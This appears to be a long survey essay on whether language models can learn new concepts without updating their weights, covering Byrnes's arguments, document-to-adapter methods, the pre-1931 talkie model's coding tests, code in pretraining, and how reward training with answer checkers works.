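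Researchers have tried to train such copies with "algorithm distillation", in which a transformer learns from recordings of other agents as they get better at a task. Byrnes objects that these experiments don't separate learning a skill from learning how to learn. Someone who watches a friend take twenty attempts to find an opponent's weak point in a video game might win in two, but only because they now know the weak point. Byrnes suggests ending the recordings well before the agents reach their best, then checking whether the transformer goes on to beat every score in the recordings.

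One commenter pointed to a graph in which a student outscored its teacher, but later agreed that the student had probably trained on better play than the graph showed. Another commenter trained a small network to imitate a rule for choosing among slot machines over 50 rounds, and reported that it kept learning successfully up to round 100. This is a real case of imitated learning that continues past its examples, but a very small one, because the rule only needs a count and an average for each machine.

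### A model that has never seen a matrix

In Byrnes's other thought experiment, developers train a language model on text from which they have removed all of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, and everything that depends on it. They then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in the model's prompt. Byrnes asks whether the model could answer hard questions that the books don't answer and develop the subject further, and he strongly predicts that it could not.

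The concepts are hard to understand because they depend on each other. A typical textbook sentence states that a row operation on a matrix has the same effect as multiplying it by an elementary matrix. A reader who doesn't know what a matrix or a row operation is can't understand this, and the definitions of those terms use other new terms. A student overcomes this over weeks or months because her brain changes as she reads, so the same sentence gradually becomes meaningful. The model has to make sense of the books afresh in every forward pass, with the same weights.

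Byrnes thinks a scratchpad helps the student only because she is learning at the same time. If she could send her notes back to herself before she had studied the subject, she would still need weeks to understand them. He doesn't think it would help the model to have the working notes of Arthur Cayley, who developed the theory of matrices in the nineteenth century. So in his view, even a complete record of how people built the field, including the thinking that published text leaves out, would not be enough.

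Byrnes says that nobody has run the experiment. A model trained only on text from before 1931 was trained on no computer programming, but matrices were well known by then. The experiment would also be hard to interpret. Much of modern physics, statistics and computing depends on linear algebra, so a model trained without it might fail because so much else was missing too.

For now, Byrnes relies on indirect evidence. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, some people who do very original work report that models fall back on familiar ideas, and models have trouble with private software unlike anything on the internet. These observations fit his theory, but they also fit the weaker theory that models learn less well from a prompt than from training.

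### Notes in place of new weights

One commenter argued that stored activations can do the job of updated weights. As a model reads, it stores each layer's results at every token and can use them when processing later tokens. For the next forward pass, it may not matter much whether an understanding of matrices, for example, comes from the weights or from these stored results.

Byrnes answered that the results can't travel back to earlier layers. A result computed in layer 7 at one token can't reach layer 4 at a later token. Understanding eigenvectors, for example, first requires some idea of matrices and of multiplying by them, and each of these uses up layers. (Eigenvectors are vectors that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning them off their line.)

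The commenter agreed about the layers but pointed out that the tokens a model writes pass through it again from the first layer. The model could write a good explanation of a matrix as a way of transforming vectors, and its early layers could quickly turn that passage into something usable. Byrnes replied that the textbooks already contain such explanations and that the model's notes only add to them. He believes no text could explain eigenvectors to this model within one forward pass.

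The disagreement is about how many successive steps it takes to grasp an unfamiliar concept from the best possible explanation, and whether a network has enough layers for them. Neither side has measured this. The experiments on planning in star graphs partly support Byrnes, since even GPT-5.4 managed only seven steps in one pass. But a good explanation can reduce the number of steps needed, just as a written line such as BCADE lets a model avoid repeating the earlier swaps.

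The commenter also suggested that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself. The model could try several analogies, notice when a passage wasn't helping and look for a better one. This might be messy and inefficient, but so was the human development of linear algebra. Byrnes answers that his claim covers reinforcement learning too, because a model trained by any method still can't change its weights while in use. His claim is a prediction about every text such a model could write, and so far it rests on his judgement.

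The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* sketches how developers might train this skill. A model would finish a task and write notes, and a fresh copy would then attempt similar and unrelated tasks with those notes. The score would depend on how well both did, with a penalty for long notes. Nobody has tested the proposal in this form.

The essay also estimates that a model could keep adding notes for 50 days before running out of room, if it can read a million tokens at once, needs half of them for its current task and adds 1,000 tokens of notes in each of ten tasks a day. By then, a newer model might be available to take over the notes and condense them. According to the essay, this should work as well as updating the weights for most practical purposes. But it also says that real gains in intelligence would come only with the next model, which fits Byrnes's view that new understanding has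 to get into the weights.

Byrnes answered a similar suggestion with the example of Grog, a man from 30,000 BC who is given a database of a thousand textbooks and told to design a cheaper laser distance sensor. Grog can look up the safety limit for a pulsed laser, but he doesn't know what a laser is. Today's models can explain what a laser is, so Byrnes applies the comparison only to fields that nobody has invented yet.

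Another reply was that much useful work needs few new concepts. AI research, for instance, can already draw on well-developed ideas from statistics, computer science and machine learning, and the commenter thinks many improvements remain that would hardly extend those ideas. Byrnes largely accepts that models can do a lot with existing concepts. He doesn't count it as learning when a model finds its way around an unfamiliar program during an eight-hour coding task. A person who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century without sleep, could do the same task, he argues, by recombining what they already knew.

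This answer narrows Byrnes's theory. Success at long tasks now counts against it only if someone can show that the task required a new concept, and there is no agreed test for that. Byrnes's own standard is demanding. He predicts that a group of human geniuses sealed off from the world for a hundred years would come out with new sciences and schools of philosophy, and that a group of language models would not.

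Byrnes allows that imitation could help to choose a learning algorithm. If developers had already written a family of algorithms that included the human one, a system could in principle use recordings of a person to identify that one. The system would then keep learning because its weights would keep changing, unlike those of a frozen network.

### How much language a child needs

Children also learn from far less language than language models do. The BabyLM project runs competitions for models trained on no more than 100 million words, a limit it chose because a child hears fewer words than that by about age 13. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. At about three quarters of a word per token, that is more than 7.5 trillion words, or 75,000 times the BabyLM limit.

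The ratio exaggerates the difference in learning speed. A thirteen-year-old doesn't know medicine, law and dozens of programming languages, and much of a model's training text serves to teach such things. Models need far less text to learn grammar and basic language understanding. The winning models in the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, outperformed some that had trained on trillions of words. Children also have advantages that a word count doesn't include. They see and handle the things people talk about, get answers to their questions, and start with a brain shaped by evolution.

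Even so, the gap is strong evidence that pretraining differs from how a child learns. It is much weaker evidence about how the finished model reasons, because two learners can acquire the same procedure in different ways. But the gap matters for Byrnes's argument, since a new field begins with very little text. Pretraining changes the weights but usually needs many examples of a concept, while in-context learning can work from a few examples but leaves the weights unchanged. People seem able to learn something lasting from a few examples.

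### Turning a document into weights

Some recent methods try to combine the two. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a network that reads a document once and produces a small change to a language model's weights. The change, called a LoRA adapter, has the form

new weights = W + αBA

Here W is one of the model's weight matrices, α is a scaling factor, and B and A are much smaller matrices. If W has 2,000 rows and 9,000 columns, it contains 18 million numbers, while B and A might contain a total of 88,000.

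The researchers trained the network by comparing two versions of the same language model, one with the document in its prompt and the other with only the adapter. Training reduced the KL divergence between their answers to questions about the document. After that, the network could produce an adapter for a new document in less than a second.

In one test, a long text contained a sentence such as "The special magic number is 0042", and the model had to give the number without the text in its prompt. It was almost always right for texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, although the adapter network had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens and the language model could normally process only about 8,000. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the model with an adapter in place of the passage reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. The main tests used a model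 with only 2 billion weights.

Byrnes was not persuaded that such methods amount to real continual learning, and the training procedure is a good reason to doubt it. The adapter learns to reproduce the answers the model gives when it can read the document. If the model can't understand a linear algebra textbook in its prompt, the adapter learns to reproduce its poor answers. However, on two sets of long documents, the model did slightly better with the adapter and a shortened text together than with the text alone. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that the adapter supplied information the model had overlooked or the shortening had removed, which would not require new understanding.

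*Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by training on the documents' actual text instead of the model's own answers. The researchers, who work for the company Interval, also applied the method to a far larger model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. With the adapter, the model's top guess for the next token of an unseen document was right 84.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% without it, so the adapter stores much of the document's wording. The test didn't measure whether the model can use an unfamiliar idea on a new problem or whether a second adapter could build on the first, both of which would be necessary to develop a new field.

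### Hundreds of new proofs

A model that solves open research problems seems to challenge Byrnes more directly. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the resulting 722 manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

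The model behind the October results very likely had substantial post-training, so the results are not evidence about pretraining alone. OpenAI describes the model as much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which had gone through reinforcement learning. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an internal model had solved over 100 open problems "in less than a month of training". OpenAI has not said how much pretraining and post-training each contributed to the model's skill.

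Mathematicians have only begun to check the manuscripts. Some come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each logical step. Leech and colleagues say 42% have a complete Lean proof, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts 127 problems, or about a third. Lean guarantees that a proof is logically valid, but not that the formal statement matches the original problem. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that match for the new results. OpenAI had by then withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired 14. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated one argument and affected two related papers.

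An earlier result from the same model shows why it matters that a written proof and its Lean version match. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a written proof and a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper.

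It is still unclear whether the October proofs contain new concepts. Many of the papers are more than 100 pages long, and OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten groups of results. Better evidence is available about ten results that GPT-6 Astra produced before its release. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the most exciting ones relied on ideas from recent papers. One, about packing balls in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions, used an argument from 2016. In the other, the model found a group (a structure mathematicians use to study symmetry) that simpler groups can't approximate in a certain way. The key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

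This fits Byrnes's view that models recombine concepts people have already written down. But human mathematicians also prove most theorems by recombining existing concepts, and Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result about groups "creative and at the same time elementary". Both results show that a model can achieve a lot without inventing a field, which supports the reply that much valuable work needs few new concepts.

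The October results are little evidence about learning over weeks or years, because each used, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. A better test would be whether a model can define a useful new concept, then keep using and extending it over months of further problems, without anyone adding it to the weights.

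## Where coding skill comes from

Byrnes's experiment would remove a whole subject from a model's training text and then put textbooks on that subject in its prompt. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, report a similar experiment for programming. They trained a language model, talkie, only on English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers, and tested whether it could write Python after seeing a few examples.

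If learning to predict prose teaches a model to reason in general, talkie should be able to apply that reasoning to a programming language it has never seen. If coding skill comes mainly from predicting code, talkie should mostly fail.

### A model from before the computer

talkie has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. The team also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of computation on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, some of which contain code.

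The test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Each problem gives the first line of a function and an English description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and a program runs the result on a few test cases. The researchers put randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples and gave each model 100 attempts at every problem. A problem counted as solved if at least one attempt passed, a measure called pass@100.

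This is a generous measure. If a model solves a problem with probability p in a single attempt, its chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

For p = 0.01, that comes to 63%. Pass@100 can therefore detect an ability that is still far too unreliable to be useful.

Levine and colleagues tested pairs of old-text and web-text models at several scales. The old-text models did far worse, although even the web-text models solved at most about a quarter of the problems. The old-text models improved slowly but steadily with scale. All their correct programs were single lines, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to a function in the prompt.

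The most interesting success involved a cipher that moves every letter five places forward in the alphabet. The prompt included the encoding function, which applies this formula to each letter:

(ord(ch) + 5 − ord("a")) % 26 + ord("a")

Here *ord* gives a letter's number in the computer's character table, where *a* is 97, and % gives the remainder after division. The letter *c* is 99, so the first part of the formula gives 99 + 5 − 97 = 7. Dividing by 26 leaves a remainder of 7, and adding 97 gives 104, the number for *h*. The letter *y* is 121, so the first part gives 29. Dividing by 26 leaves a remainder of 3, and adding 97 gives 100, the number for *d*, because the shift continues from *a* after it passes *z*.

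talkie had to write the decoding function. It copied the line and changed the first plus to a minus, which is correct. For *d*, the new formula gives 100 − 5 − 97 = −2. Python defines the remainder of −2 after division by 26 as 24, and 24 + 97 = 121, so the *y* comes back. In the language C, the remainder would be −2, and the same edit would turn *d* into an underscore. The encoding function doesn't reveal which rule Python follows, so for these letters talkie was probably lucky.

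Levine and colleagues think the success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is possible, because people wrote about ciphers long before 1931, and talkie could have learned from those texts that decoding undoes encoding. But talkie could also have succeeded by chance. The line contains four operators. If a model copied the line and replaced one operator at random with one of three others, there would be twelve possible edits, one of them correct. In 100 attempts, the model would make the correct edit at least once with a probability above 99.9%. Chance would be a poor explanation if talkie wrote the minus sign in most of its attempts, but the report doesn't include how often it did.

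### Why the twins differ

Talkie differs from its twin in the quality of its training text as well as the missing code. Text from before 1931 exists only on paper, so software has to transcribe scanned pages, and it makes many mistakes. For example, the transcription of a scanned page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* has stray carets and brackets in the middle of words. In controlled experiments, models trained on such transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained with the same computation on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. A model trained on such pages may learn to treat odd punctuation as noise, which would be a particular handicap in Python.

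The old texts also cover different subjects. talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests overall, but about half of the difference disappeared when the researchers removed questions that would make no sense in 1930. The two models did similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. If bad scans had damaged every skill equally, these skills would have suffered as much as coding did, so the lack of code probably explains much of the coding gap. Measuring how much would require a third model, trained on modern web pages without any code.

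Another problem may have raised talkie's coding score. Some later text got past the filter, often because a document had the wrong date or a modern introduction, so talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. If text about computing also got through, the score would overstate what a model can learn from old prose. When talkie came out, Willison (2026), in a post also called *Introducing talkie*, hoped the team would release the training data. Levine replied that they would do their best to share it or the scripts to reproduce it. Either would let other researchers search the data for code.

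A larger model would show whether the slow improvement continues. Levine and colleagues planned to release one at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, and estimated that they could eventually collect over a trillion tokens of old text. *Chronologic*, a September 2026 study of how well language models represent the past, still used the version with 13 billion weights. When it tested the probabilities that models give to authentic historical answers, talkie's base model did best in every category. This suggests that most of talkie's training text is old, although it can't rule out small leaks of later text.

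The results so far fit Byrnes's prediction that a model can't master an unfamiliar subject from its prompt, but they support it only weakly, because talkie is tiny by current standards and its prompts contained a few functions rather than a textbook. They are stronger evidence against the idea that a moderate amount of prose is enough for a model to learn programming.

### Teaching talkie to repair software

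talkie did much better relative to its twin after training on code. A developer called ricdomolm, in *talkie-1930-coder*, trained it on 100,000 records of AI agents fixing bugs. Each record contains the commands an agent typed, the computer's responses and the agent's changes to the program. The training used next-token prediction, with the loss counted only on what the agent wrote.

The records came from *SWE-smith* (2025), a method for producing many practice tasks. It takes real Python projects that have tests and inserts bugs, for example by having a language model rewrite part of the code or by undoing a fix that programmers once made. An agent then tries to make the tests pass again.

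The developer tested the trained model on 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. A model gets the report and the whole project, and its changes have to pass tests it can't see. Over five runs, talkie solved an average of 20 tasks (4.5%). The web-trained twin, which had the same extra training, solved an average of about 26 tasks (5.8%) over three runs, according to the companion page *talkie-web-coder*. The twin's individual runs solved 31, 23 and 23 tasks, and two of talkie's runs also solved 23, so the difference may be partly chance.

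Thus talkie, trained on prose written before computers, did nearly as well as its twin, trained on the web. The 100,000 examples seem to have been enough to give talkie most of the twin's advantage. But both models solved only about one task in twenty, presumably among the easiest, and a difference in skill might appear only on harder tasks.

Models with far more code in their pretraining gained much more from similar records. SWE-smith's model solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified after training on only about 5,000 records. It started from a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion weights, which had already trained on trillions of tokens, mostly code. *mini-coder*, an earlier project by the developer of talkie-1930-coder, reached 26.8% by training a modern Qwen model with only 4 billion weights on 400,000 records. These models differ from talkie in too many ways for a controlled comparison.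 Better and more plentiful pretraining text could explain the 4-billion-weight model's higher score, but size can't, because that model is smaller than talkie.

### GPT-3, GPT-J and Codex

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced HumanEval, showed the effect of training on code. It compared GPT-3 with Codex, a family of models trained on 159 gigabytes of Python from the code-sharing site GitHub. It also tested GPT-J, an open model whose training text was about 8% GitHub code. GPT-3's training text included only code that happened to be on ordinary web pages. GPT-3 could write very simple programs, but it solved almost none of the HumanEval problems in one attempt.

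| Model | Weights | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex, smaller version | 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex, largest version | 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |

The smaller Codex has a twentieth of GPT-J's weights but did slightly better, because all of its extra training was on the programming language used in the test. GPT-J seems to have done at least as well as talkie's web-trained twin, even though the twin has twice as many weights, used somewhat more computation and had examples in its prompt. The tests for GPT-J and the twin were not identical, but the comparison suggests that a model learns much less from the little code on ordinary web pages than from training data that is deliberately 8% code.

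Chen and colleagues expected Codex to benefit from starting with GPT-3's weights, since the coding problems are written in English. The models that started from GPT-3 learned faster but ended up no better than models trained on code from scratch. The researchers suspected this was because the code collection was so large. Code files also contain a good deal of English in comments and descriptions, so the models trained from scratch still learned some English.

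The head start from earlier training matters more when there is less text to learn from. In *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, Peña and Herbold (2026) trained models from scratch on text about software, such as bug reports, programmers' notes on their changes and developers' discussions. These models usually did much worse than existing language models, both at understanding such text and at general language tests. They were competitive only when they were small and had plenty of text. Extra training on the same text gave existing models small and mostly inconclusive gains. The study didn't test programming, so it doesn't show whether training on text about software helps a model write software.

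### How much code to use, and what else it improves

Developers now include a great deal of code in pretraining. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that code made up about 17% of Llama 3's 15.6 trillion pretraining tokens. That is more than 2.5 trillion tokens of code, over 25 times as many as Codex processed.

One reason is a belief that training on code improves reasoning in general. Fu, Peng and Khot (2022), in *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, noticed that the original GPT-3 was poor at reasoning in written steps, while later OpenAI models that had trained on code were good at it. They suggested that this ability was probably a side effect of training on code. But the later models also differed in other ways, so the comparison couldn't show whether code was the cause.

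*To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports controlled experiments on models of 470 million to 2.8 billion weights, trained with and without code and tested on both ordinary-language and programming tasks. Compared with training on text alone, the best recipes with code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and knowledge of the world by up to 4.2%, and programming scores rose twelvefold. The percentages are relative, so an 8.2% gain would raise a score of 50 to about 54.

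The team also trained small models on the same number of tokens with different shares of code. Reasoning in ordinary language was best when a quarter of the tokens were code. As the share rose, programming kept improving, but knowledge of the world got worse, since code contains little about history or geography.

In such an experiment, every added token of code replaces a token of prose, so a decline in performance could come from the missing prose. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, therefore ran a second version that kept the amount of prose fixed and added code. More code helped with mathematics and with tasks that required a structured answer, such as turning a sentence into a logical formula. It could hurt on tasks that depended on grammar or on facts about the world. Code seems to help most on tasks that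 resemble code.

Training on prose may also improve a model's programming. For Qwen 2.5 Coder, Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared training mixtures with different shares of code, general text and mathematics. A mixture with 70% code gave better programming results than mixtures with 85% or 100%. Aryabumi and colleagues, by contrast, found that programming scores kept rising with more code. The added mathematics, the tests or the size of the models might explain the difference. In both studies, models needed a large share of code to program well.

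### What is unusual about code

A mathematician can leave out a step that her readers will fill in, but a program has to give the computer every step, although much of the procedure may be in other files. Code still mostly leaves out the programmer's failed attempts and her reasons for choosing one design over another.

Because the rules of code are exact, earlier code often determines what has to come later. If a function stores the width of a page under the name *w*, a calculation forty lines below may make sense only with *w*. A model that has lost track of what *w* means will have a higher loss. Suppose code makes up 17% of the training text and one code token in ten depends on keeping track of variables. These tokens are then 1.7% of the total, so if the model's average excess loss over all tokens is 0.01 nats, its average on these tokens is at most 0.01 / 0.017 ≈ 0.59 nats. Where only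 one token is right, the model must typically give it a probability of about 0.55 or more. The same excess loss doesn't guarantee that the model has learned a reasoning step that affects one token in 10,000. So training on prediction favours programming skills much more strongly than rare kinds of reasoning in prose.

Code can also come with a record of its effects. In the Python session where *a* is 3 and *b* is 5, the swap sets *a* to 5 and *b* to 3, and the next line prints 1.67 for *a* / *b*. Most program files don't contain such results, but a developer can run the program and record the value of every variable after every line. Meta trained its research model CWM (2025) on many such records. For prose, Ruan and colleagues had to use a model to guess the writer's missing thoughts, and nobody could check the guesses. The record of a running program is exact, but it doesn't show what the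 programmer was thinking.

Tests can also sort working programs from broken ones, while an essay on the causes of a war has no comparable check. Developers can use tests to discard faulty training examples and to set rewards in reinforcement learning.

None of this ensures that a model learns the rules themselves. Much code is repetitive, and a model can predict standard passages from memory. The drop in accuracy when Python counts from one suggests that some skill depends on familiar patterns. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied which properties of code make it useful for training. They trained existing models on code that they had damaged in different ways, then tested the models on reasoning, mathematics and programming. Damaging the code's structure generally reduced performance more than damaging its meaning, and even code with misleading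 content remained useful if it kept its regular appearance. Pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, could work as well as real code. The models were already pretrained, so the results may not apply to learning code for the first time. But the results suggest that some of the benefit comes from orderly, step-by-step text and doesn't require learning what each program does.

### Coding systems in late 2026

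Today's coding systems can do far more than complete a short function, but all the leading ones have had extensive post-training, so their results can't show what training on prediction alone can achieve.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions for a processor. The copies worked in parallel through nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost about $20,000. Their compiler was 100,000 lines long and could build a working version of the Linux operating system. The project had advantages that most programming lacks. Extensive test suites for C compilers already existed, and the agents could check their compiler against GCC, an established one. The model also had plenty of textbooks and open-source compilers to learn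 from in training. The compiler still needed GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it produced was inefficient.

Standard tests allow comparisons between models, but they have problems too. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI explained why it had stopped relying on that benchmark. It examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that has memorized the accepted solution can pass a test that would reject a different correct one, so a very high score may partly measure memory.

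A good score on one kind of task may also be weak evidence of skill at others. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) argues that developers who tune a model for SWE-bench should test it on other programming tasks before claiming a general improvement. Companies have meanwhile moved to newer tests, such as FrontierSWE v2. By Anthropic's own figures, reported in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on that test and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 62.3%. Users can't turn off the reasoning Fable 5.2 does before answering, so they can't test how well it codes without that reasoning.

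The research organisation METR measures how long a task a model can complete, judging a task's length by the time skilled people need for it. METR tests the model on many tasks, most of them in software, and fits a curve that relates task length to the model's success rate. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-5 at 214 minutes, compared with about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4. In May 2026, METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours.

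METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, so the measurement doesn't show that it can replace someone for two working days. METR's tasks are also more self-contained than much ordinary programming work.

In November 2026, OpenAI published its base models' loss on text they had not trained on, which helps separate the effects of pretraining from those of what follows it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to models that reason before answering, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply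 larger.

Models got much better at coding in those years. The time horizon grew about sixtyfold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or nearly fiftyfold if the correction lowered GPT-5's value by a full 20%. Willison (2026) writes in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* that coding agents became reliable enough for daily use in November 2025, with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. If Mowshowitz is right, better text prediction explains little of this improvement at OpenAI.

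OpenAI acknowledges that it based the figures on only a small amount of text, and changes in how its models split text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. An average loss can also obscure large improvements on a few important tokens, such as those that determine whether a program works. The pattern has changed since GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz describes a huge improvement in pretraining between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so better prediction may have contributed much more to the coding skill of OpenAI's newest models.

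## What reinforcement learning adds to prediction

Even if Mowshowitz is right about how much of OpenAI's progress came from post-training, how much prediction contributed depends on what post-training does. It may teach a model new ways to reason, or it may make the model use reasoning it had already learned from text. Most research on this question concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems and a program checks its answers.

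### One problem, four attempts

Suppose a problem asks for the square root of 1,369, and the stored answer is 37. The model attempts the problem four times, at a temperature high enough for the attempts to differ. In the first attempt, it squares 35, gets 1,225, then tries 37 and answers 37. In the second, it squares 37 incorrectly and answers 36. In the third, it guesses 39, and in the fourth, it never reaches an answer. A checker compares only the final answer with the stored one, so the first attempt gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. For a coding problem, the checker would run the model's program on a set of tests.

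The training algorithm then compares the attempts with each other. A common algorithm called GRPO computes an "advantage" for each one:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed attempt has one of −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make every token of the successful attempt more likely and every token of the failed attempts less likely. It then repeats this thousands of times on other problems.

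The checker doesn't evaluate the method, so if the model had used the trick with the last digit, it would also have answered 37 and received the full reward. If all the attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 98% chance of failing 16 times in a row. Reward training therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, which pretraining provides.

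Reinforcement learning with an answer checker rewards a model only for correct answers, whereas next-token prediction rewards it for matching what someone wrote, even if that was wrong. Prediction provides feedback at every token, while an attempt of several thousand tokens receives only a single number as its reward. The advantage of reinforcement learning over pretraining is that the model works from its own text, including its mistakes, and an attempt that corrects a mistake gets the same reward as one without any. The reward also doesn't require the model's working to look like a person's.

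### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek applied this method directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights. The team skipped the usual training on worked examples because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. It used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning before its answer, and rewarded the model for correct answers and for keeping to that format.

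At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The team tested it on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives an older final figure of 71.0%.) Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's.

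The answers also grew much longer, although no reward depended on length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often. In one solution, it interrupted itself with the word and went back over an equation.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, and people found its reasoning hard to read. To train the later DeepSeek-R1, the team added thousands of conversational examples and a reward for staying in one language. That reward made the reasoning easier to follow but slightly lowered the model's scores, which counts a little against the likeness claim.

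The jump from 15.6% to 77.9% shows that reward training can greatly improve a base model without human solutions to imitate. It doesn't show where the reasoning came from, because the base model could already solve some AIME problems, and reward training may have made it solve those more often without enabling it to solve new ones.

### What "already there" could mean

Many versions of reward training include a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, give the formula for the best possible result under such a penalty:

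new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The formula seems to support the view that rewards only redistribute probability among answers the model could already give. But suppose correct answers have a total probability of 1% and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies their probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and after rescaling they make up 99.6% of the total. A language model also gives every possible text some probability, however small, including a proof of any theorem that has one. In this sense all correct reasoning is "already there" in every model, even an untrained one. (DeepSeek also replaced the reference model for the penalty every 400 steps, so its model could drift a long way.)

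The useful question is how rare a correct answer was before reward training. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves within k attempts (k was 100 in the talkie tests). They usually draw a larger number of attempts, n, and count the correct ones, c. The chance that k of these attempts, chosen at random, include a correct one is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With two correct answers in ten attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

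Reward training can make a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but reduce the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 2%. After reward training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 3.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

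Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. In one experiment, they trained Qwen 2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
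|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning made the model about three times as likely to solve a new problem on the first attempt, but reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A reward-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others.

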